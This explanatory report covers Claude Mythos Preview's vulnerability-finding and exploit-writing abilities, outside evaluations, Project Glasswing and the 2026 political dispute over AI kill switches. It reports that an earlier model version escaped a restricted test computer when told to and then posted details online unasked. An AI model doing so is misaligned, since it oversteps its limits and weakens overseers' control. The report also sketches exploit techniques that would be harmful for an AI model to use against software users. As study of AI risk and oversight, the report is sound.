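# Claude Mythos and Donald Trump's April 2026 remark on an AI kill switch

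## Before April 2026: the Trump administration, Anthropic and the idea of an AI kill switch

On 15 April 2026 the Fox Business programme *Mornings with Maria* broadcast an interview in which the host, Maria Bartiromo, asked President Donald Trump whether there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. Trump's answer began, "There should be."

The network had taped the interview the day before, according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). A week earlier Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and news reports linked Trump's answer to alarm about the model. The answer contrasted with Trump's record. His administration had spent fifteen months dismantling AI rules, and less than seven weeks before the broadcast he had ordered every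 federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

### The terms

Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce new text or computer code. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) defines a frontier model as "the most advanced general purpose model at any moment". Only a few companies build such models, so in practice a rule about frontier models applies only to those companies.

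A chatbot waits after each answer, but an AI agent works through many steps without anyone approving each one, using tools its operator gives it, such as the ability to run programs or use websites. The basic case for being able to stop an agent rests on two points that Judge Rita Lin listed as undisputed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), models like Claude can produce responses at odds with the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk grows when a model acts in the world with little supervision.

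Much of the alarm over Mythos was about people using a model to break into computers. Programs contain mistakes, or bugs. For example, a program might set aside room for a name of 100 characters but never check the length of the name it receives, so that a longer name spills over into neighbouring memory. A bug that an intruder can take advantage of is a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of doing so, such as the exact string of characters that makes the machine run the intruder's commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it and no repair exists. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto "czar", said on a podcast that a model that gets better at writing code gets better at finding bugs, and therefore vulnerabilities, and therefore at "stringing together multiple vulnerabilities and creating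 an exploit" (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

A kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system quickly. The term doesn't specify who controls the switch or what it stops. It covers an engineer at a bank who can halt one misbehaving agent, a developer who can cut off every customer from a model, and a government that could order a data centre to shut down. People in Washington were already discussing two very different versions before Bartiromo asked her question. One was a safety device that a think tank wanted the government to require, and the other was a power over military software that the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might have.

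### Trump and AI rules, 2024 to March 2026

Trump had called AI dangerous on Bartiromo's programme before. In an interview that Fox Business published on 2 February 2024, when he was out of office, he called a possible central bank digital currency very dangerous, then said AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything". He was worried about deepfakes, and The Washington Times (2024) quoted his example of a video in which a fake version of himself endorsed a company's product. He said he could not tell the fake from the real thing. "Something has to be done about this," he said, "and it has to be done fast." He also mentioned national security, again because even experts could not spot a fake. The quoted remarks do not mention agents, hacking or switching anything off, so they are weak evidence that he had long wanted a kill switch.

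In office, Trump took the opposite approach. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, he revoked President Joe Biden's order instructing AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order whose stated aims were American leadership and AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

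Vice President JD Vance took the message to an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the audience, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). In the line that people remembered, he said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

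Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gives several examples of other officials being ruder. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win regulations favourable to itself. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

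On 14 March 2025, while the White House was drawing up an AI Action Plan, Jason Van Beek asked it to make off-switches compulsory in all advanced AI systems. He did so in the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025). The institute is a think tank best known for a 2023 open letter on the dangers of AI. Van Beek had spent twenty years on the staff of John Thune, by then the Republican leader of the Senate, and he tailored the request to the White House by putting it under a heading about protecting the presidency from losing power to "an out-of-control AI or rival authority".

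Van Beek's definition is much more exact than anything in the Bartiromo interview. He defines an off-switch as an automatic mechanism that halts an AI system as soon as it shows dangerous or noncompliant behaviour, after which only a human can turn the system back on. Developers would have to build it in and test it regularly. The most capable and autonomous systems would need a dead-man's switch, which stops a machine unless somebody keeps signalling that it may run. He wanted a similar control in the chips behind the riskiest models. These chips would need regular licence renewals from authorised servers and would disable themselves if the renewals stopped or the chips were outside approved territory. The proposal's weakness is that the mechanism must first recognise dangerous behaviour, and the passage on off-switches does not explain how it would.

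A year later, on 20 March 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked Congress for a law but did not ask for off-switches to be part of it. The framework followed from an executive order of December 2025, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains, and went further than the administration's earlier strategy papers by calling for specific legislation. Much of it concerns children, electricity bills, copyright and free speech. The White House told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and to bar states from regulating AI development at all.

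The only recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies should have enough technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and should plan for any concerns in consultation with developers. The White House did not propose licensing, compulsory testing before release or a means of shutdown. According to GZERO Media, it held back because of China, as Sacks had warned that rules of any kind could slow American firms in the race with Chinese ones. This was the administration's settled position less than three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos.

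### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had already worked with the U.S. military before the two fell out, a history that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out as undisputed fact. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The military terms of use were looser than the public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly what the Pentagon did with the model.

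In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, without reaching agreement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a mainly practical objection to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He objected to the surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a full picture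 of anyone's life, which the law had not foreseen.

The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations may go ahead. This argument has some merit. According to Michael, the flexibility Anthropic offered at a December meeting was that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin did not rule on who was right about the policy, and everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could hire another supplier.

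On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might force it to provide Claude without limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its product as essential.

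At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" had tried to strong-arm the military. He directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology at once and wrote that the government "will not do business with them again!" The Pentagon, however, got six months to phase Claude out, because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies cleared for classified work (Fortune, 2026). Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. He described the company as "out-of-control" and complained that it had put limits on its AI, but he did not suggest in the post that the AI itself was dangerous.

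A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter was dated 3 March and reached the company on 4 March, which is why accounts differ on when the designation happened. Congress wrote the underlying law to address the risk that "an adversary" might tamper with a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it. No administration had publicly applied the label to an American company before. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that the designation could reach only work done under Pentagon contracts, and government lawyers later conceded in court that Hegseth's wider ban on contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

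Agencies obeyed anyway. On 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and by the end of the week they were gone from its systems. In April Bessent would summon the heads of the big banks to warn them about Mythos.

### The kill switch the Pentagon feared

To justify the designation, the Pentagon had to explain how Anthropic might act as a saboteur. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or change the model's behaviour in the middle of a military operation. At a hearing on 24 March, according to MeriTalk, the government's lawyers called this a "kill switch" and cited it as one of the hypothetical dangers that justified blacklisting the company. Three weeks before Trump said that there should be a kill switch for some AI agents, his administration's lawyers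 were telling a federal judge that the possibility of one in Anthropic's hands was an unacceptable risk. The two positions can be reconciled, since a switch controlled by the government differs from one controlled by a supplier, but Trump's answer did not address that distinction.

There was little evidence that Anthropic had such a switch. Lin reviewed it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector business, had testified that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had it. Outside contractors ran Claude on classified systems cut off from other networks, and a delivered model does not change by itself. Anthropic could replace it only by supplying a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test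 first. Michael's further declaration did not dispute any of this. The government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its product without the Pentagon's consent, and that an audit of the matter was under way. Axios' *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that as of July, Lin still saw no evidence that Anthropic could "flip some kind of kill switch". In August she ruled for the company on most of its claims.

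On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked both the ban on federal use and the designation, finding that the measures looked designed to punish Anthropic for criticising the government in the press. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, and she suspended the order for seven days, to 2 April. A second designation, under a different statute, remained the subject of a separate case in Washington. Separately, before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies on what the new model could do.

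## 7 April: what Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

### The leak of 26 March

The public first learned of Mythos by accident, on the day Lin blocked the ban on Anthropic's products. The software behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and the company seems to have forgotten to do this for some of its drafts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftover pictures and banners, but one was a draft announcement of a new model. Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune, the magazine that broke the story, alerted it. The company blamed human error and said its AI tools were not involved.

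*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the draft's warnings about hacking. Anthropic had written that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and that more such models would follow and would exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could cope. It planned to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus, previously its largest. A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change". Fortune published the article twelve days before the official announcement, so its readers could already know roughly what Anthropic was going to say. The draft was written for a product launch, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic meant to present the model than of what its staff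 privately feared.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The company first held the model back for 24 hours to test whether it would damage Anthropic's own systems. It had never done this with an earlier model.

### The announcement and the decision to hold the model back

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe if that ability spread to people with bad intentions. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped eventually to sell models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

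A system card is a developer's long report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it was withholding the model largely because its hacking skills could be misused. According to a footnote, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for dangerous models, did not require this decision. Under that policy, Anthropic had looked at chemical and biological weapons, models that pursue the wrong goals and AI that speeds up AI research, and had concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. Such decisions are rare. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi could name only one earlier model that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless.

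Anthropic assessed loss of control separately. It said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, meaning roughly that it behaved most reliably as its makers intended, but that it probably also posed the greatest risk of acting against their wishes. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. In one test, a tester told an earlier version to try to escape from a restricted test computer. It succeeded, then posted details of its escape online without being asked. Anthropic judged the overall risk from such behaviour to be very low, but higher than for its previous models.

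### Thousands of flaws, almost all unpatched

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post by the company's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives the details. The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked it in about a paragraph to look for a vulnerability, and left it to work. In nearly every case it needed no further human help.

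Anthropic chose three examples for the announcement, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed.

The oldest flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that people choose for its security and often run on firewalls. An attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it, which is serious for a firewall, but Carlini and colleagues did not report that the flaw let anyone take the machine over. They found it in about a thousand runs, which together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

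A second flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to read and write video. Developers test FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem, because the line fails only on a video file so odd that ordinary software would never produce it. The model found the flaw by reading the code and reasoning about it, so it didn't need to hit on the right file by chance. However, Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it.

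The third example was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers. The model combined the flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen such chains, each using two to four vulnerabilities. To use one, an attacker would already need an account on the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

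A fourth case, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was the most alarming that Carlini and colleagues could discuss. The flaw let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit by itself in several hours. An outside security firm had shown that Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

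Beyond these cases, readers mostly had to take Anthropic's word, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched on 7 April and describing them would have helped attackers. Much of the delay came from Anthropic, which had people check the serious findings before reporting them to avoid overwhelming volunteer programmers with bad reports. For some of the secret findings, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash and so existed in April. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this proved nothing about the contents of the documents, which could have been empty.

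The word "thousands" was an extrapolation from 198 of the model's reports, which professional reviewers had checked. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the rest, they had over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But the 198 were a small share of the reports, and probably not a random sample, because Anthropic sent reviewers the worst-looking flaws first.

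Later figures mostly bear the claim out. In a follow-up of 22 May under the same main title, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had by then examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. The model had overrated more than a third, a worse record than the April sample suggested. Even so, at that rate the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by their own ratings, most of them in the partners' own software.

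Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to send fewer reports because they could not keep up. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public count that includes less serious flaws and those found by its other models. As of 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers were known to have patched 629 of them, about one in eight.

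### The Firefox comparison

To compare the model directly with an older one, Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Firefox 147, a version of Mozilla's web browser. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had spent two weeks searching Firefox and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla classed as high-severity. Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to turn these vulnerabilities into exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000.

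For Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned this exercise into a fixed test, described in the system card. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, so it did not have to find any flaws itself. It also received the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside a mock-up of the process that handles a page's content. The mock-up left out some defences, including the sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. To earn full marks, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript on a web page should never be able to do. A crash that the model could partly control earned half marks. Anthropic ran five attempts per group, 250 in all.

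Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Carlini and colleagues compare the 181 with two successes by Opus 4.6, but those two come from the earlier exercise, which had a different set-up and for which Anthropic gives no exact number of attempts. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 through the new test, where it again succeeded twice (0.8% of 250 attempts), so the comparison holds under the same conditions. That percentage, like the others below, comes from *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the system card's charts.

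| Share of attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploit, all flaws | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Full or partial success, all flaws | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Full exploit, two most useful flaws removed | about 0% | 4.4% |
| Full or partial success, two most useful flaws removed | 7.6% | 85.2% |

Almost all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two Firefox flaws, and when Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws by then, and the test left out the sandbox that would have limited the damage in a real browser. Still, the test shows that Mythos Preview could repeatedly pick the most promising flaws from a large set and turn them into full exploits, which Opus 4.6 could not do.

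Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had elsewhere built a browser exploit that combined four flaws and did get past the sandbox, but they gave no details because nobody had fixed the flaws. Somewhat better evidence came in May from ExploitBench, a test that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 old flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. The test left the engine's own sandbox switched on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported that Mythos Preview took over the whole engine, which is like taking over a browser tab, for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any of the flaws with the same tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the test's designers checked the transcripts. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos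 Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found an improvement over earlier models.

### Why exploits worried Anthropic more than flaws

The research group Epoch AI points out that finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. A defender can manage with only the first, because a company can repair a flaw in its software without building an exploit. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

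Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 in the same terms in March, in its post on the work with Mozilla. It said that the model's weakness at writing exploits gave defenders the advantage, that the gap was unlikely to last very long, and that the company would have to consider further safeguards once it closed. The gap closed within about a month. Six weeks after the announcement, Cheng and colleagues wrote that their greatest concern in testing had been Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The March post shows that the company already had this concern before the announcement.

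In the test results, too, Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a short description, it scored 83% to Opus 4.6's 67%, a much smaller gap than in the Firefox test. The gap was large again when Carlini and colleagues ran models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

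AI models that can write exploits also weaken the protection that patches give. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which exposes everyone who has not yet installed it. Until now, a skilled person needed days or weeks to turn a fix into an exploit, which gave users some time to update. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An organisation that takes a month to install updates can no longer count on attackers being slow.

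The model also lowered the skill an attacker would need. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried this or how often it failed, so it is an anecdote. But far more people want to break into a bank than know how, so if this result is typical, it matters more for crime than any of the benchmark scores.

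Carlini and colleagues did not expect attackers to keep the advantage. When fuzzing tools first appeared, some people feared that they would mainly help criminals, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expected the same of AI models in the long run, with developers using them to catch flaws before releasing code. They worried about the years in between, when old software is full of flaws and the people who fix it work at human speed.

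### A by-product of better coding

Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its new hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. Outsiders can't check this because the company does not publish its training data, but the explanation is plausible, and Sacks gave much the same one on his podcast. To repair a program, a programmer has to work out what the code is meant to do and then find the inputs that make it do something else. An attacker needs to know the same things. Writing an exploit also takes a lot of trial and error, so a model that can run a program, see why an attempt failed and try again for hours will be better at it, even if its developers didn't intend that.

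This makes the problem harder to contain. A developer probably could not remove the hacking skill without making the model worse at writing code, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Other companies that improved their models' coding would also tend to produce models that can hack. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. If they were right, keeping this one model off the market could only delay the spread of these skills.

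### Project Glasswing

Anthropic planned to use that time to let the makers of important software search their own products first. It named the programme after a butterfly whose transparent wings let it hide in plain sight, as a software flaw can. There were eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services run much of the world's everyday software and cloud computing, NVIDIA and Broadcom design chips, Cisco makes network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell computer security. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and one bank, JPMorganChase, also took part. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

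Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for free use of its model, and gave $4 million in cash to groups that maintain open-source software. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it generated. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

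The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Automated monitors watched for misuse, such as writing computer worms, but Anthropic did not set them to block anything, because defenders testing a system often have to do what an attacker would. The programme's safety thus depended mainly on Anthropic choosing trustworthy partners, which can't work for a product that anyone with a credit card can buy. For a general release, Anthropic intended to block the most dangerous requests automatically, and it planned to try out the safeguards on a less capable Opus model. On 22 May it still thought that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for models of this class. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme's extension to about 150 more organisations.

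Everyone outside the programme had to wait for the partners' patches or use weaker models. Carlini and colleagues advised them to install updates faster and to start using the models already available at once, since these could find many serious flaws even if they were poor at exploiting them.

None of the named launch partners was a government agency. Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about what the model could do in attack and defence, and it offered to help federal, state and local governments assess the risks. Although it was still in court against the Pentagon, it argued, in language the White House could have used, that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". It suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might take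 over such large security projects in the longer term. The announcement did not propose a way to shut a model down.

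## 7 to 14 April: outside tests of Mythos and doubts about the alarm

For six days almost everything the public knew about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. On Monday 13 April, the day before Fox Business taped its interview with Trump, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its own tests. AISI called the model a step up in a field already moving quickly, but could not say whether it would get into a well-defended network. Several well-known researchers thought the alarm was exaggerated, and later evidence has supported them on some points.

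### The British tests

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Two years before the Mythos tests, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. The first was a set of short capture-the-flag puzzles, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness. The model must find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

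A puzzle of this sort tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder must link dozens of steps across many machines. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem added that such puzzles are unrealistic and fairly simple, and seldom include the monitoring that defenders use. For these reasons, AISI also built cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

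Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 7% or as high as 65%. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still getting further as it neared that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing could expect better results.

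The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial machinery, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the machinery.

### What this meant for a bank

AISI acknowledged that its ranges were easy. Nobody was defending them, and they lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also given the model network access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access.

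A large bank is a much harder target because its staff watch for alerts and can cut off a suspicious machine. On the range, a failed attempt used only computing time, but in a bank each failure might reveal the intruder, so a model that fails seven times in ten may be caught before it succeeds. The April result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview could have broken into a well-run bank unaided. It also doesn't show that the model would have failed, because AISI had not tested it against such a network.

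Banks still had reasons to worry. A bank's old systems, or those of a small supplier connected to them, may resemble "The Last Ones", and a criminal with a stolen password could have used the model to carry out the rest of an attack. AISI had also planted a route in the range for models to find, so the exercise did not test Anthropic's claim about unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, which banks use too. AISI gave organisations conventional advice to install security updates regularly, control access and keep thorough logs.

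### The sceptics' case

The security researcher Bruce Schneier said in a video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, that Anthropic was convincing people of an "amazing step change" when the evidence so far suggested there might not have been one. He thought many smaller models were just as capable. Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Anthropic had tested Mythos with sandboxing turned off.

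Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that it was hard to tell how much better the model was while Anthropic kept it private. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* repeated a complaint from the technology site Tom's Hardware that the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws rested on few reviewed reports. Both objections were fair in April, though the larger review that Anthropic published in May mostly supported its claim.

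XBOW, an outside offensive security firm, also had ten experts test the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* gives their results. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW called the model "a major advance" but rated its judgement as mediocre on a test of whether commands were safe to run. It also found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and given more time often did as well or better for less money.

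The improvement was incremental on some tasks and much larger on others. Newport relied on the CyberGym scores, where Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was modest, and he reasonably called this solid progress rather than a "nightmarish leap". AISI similarly described the puzzle results as "continued improvement" and reserved "significant improvement" for the multi-step attacks. But Anthropic was most worried about exploits, where the gap was very large. Marcus was right that the Firefox test left out the sandbox, but Mythos Preview was also well ahead in the later Chrome test, which kept the engine's own sandbox on.

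### Could cheaper models do the same?

Stanislav Fort made the most detailed challenge in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, whose own AI system for finding flaws competes with Anthropic's offering. He gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code behind the FreeBSD flaw, explained its role, and prompted them to look for security problems. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, when Anthropic was charging at least $25 for Mythos Preview. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to find. One model identified the whole problem, while another labelled the code "robust".

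Fort had done a large part of the search himself by choosing which code to show the models. He said his tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own. People often quoted him as if the tests had shown this, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

A reader, Chase Brower, found a more serious problem when he gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on the repaired code, three times each. Three wrongly reported a flaw every time, and only one was right every time. This makes the eight-out-of-eight result much weaker evidence, because a model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one would be of little use on a large program. Fort replied that the system around the model has to catch such errors, and he regards that system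 as more important than the model.

AISLE then tested this idea with a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that searched an entire codebase without being told where to look. It found the same FreeBSD flaw, using models as small as the cheapest in the first test. AISLE knew about the flaw when it built the scanner, so this was easier than a blind search, but the company also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. By June, Fort claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE matched Mythos at finding zero-days with widely available models. AISLE was praising its own product, though Fort says that maintainers had independently confirmed every finding.

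Small models did less well at writing exploits. The code for the FreeBSD attack was over 1,000 bytes long, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview got round this by spreading the code over 15 separate requests to the server. When Fort described the obstacle to the small models, none of them proposed this solution. Several suggested others, which he did not test. He accepted that a model like Mythos stood apart in this kind of creative engineering, though he expected the gap to narrow if the small models could use proper tools.

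If Fort is right about finding flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protected the public less than Anthropic's announcement implied. That doesn't mean there was little to worry about, because flaws that cheap models can find are within reach of many more people than the few dozen organisations in Project Glasswing.

### What Anthropic had to gain

Marcus wrote that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". Anthropic benefited from the attention. Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very good, and Project Glasswing introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest software buyers.

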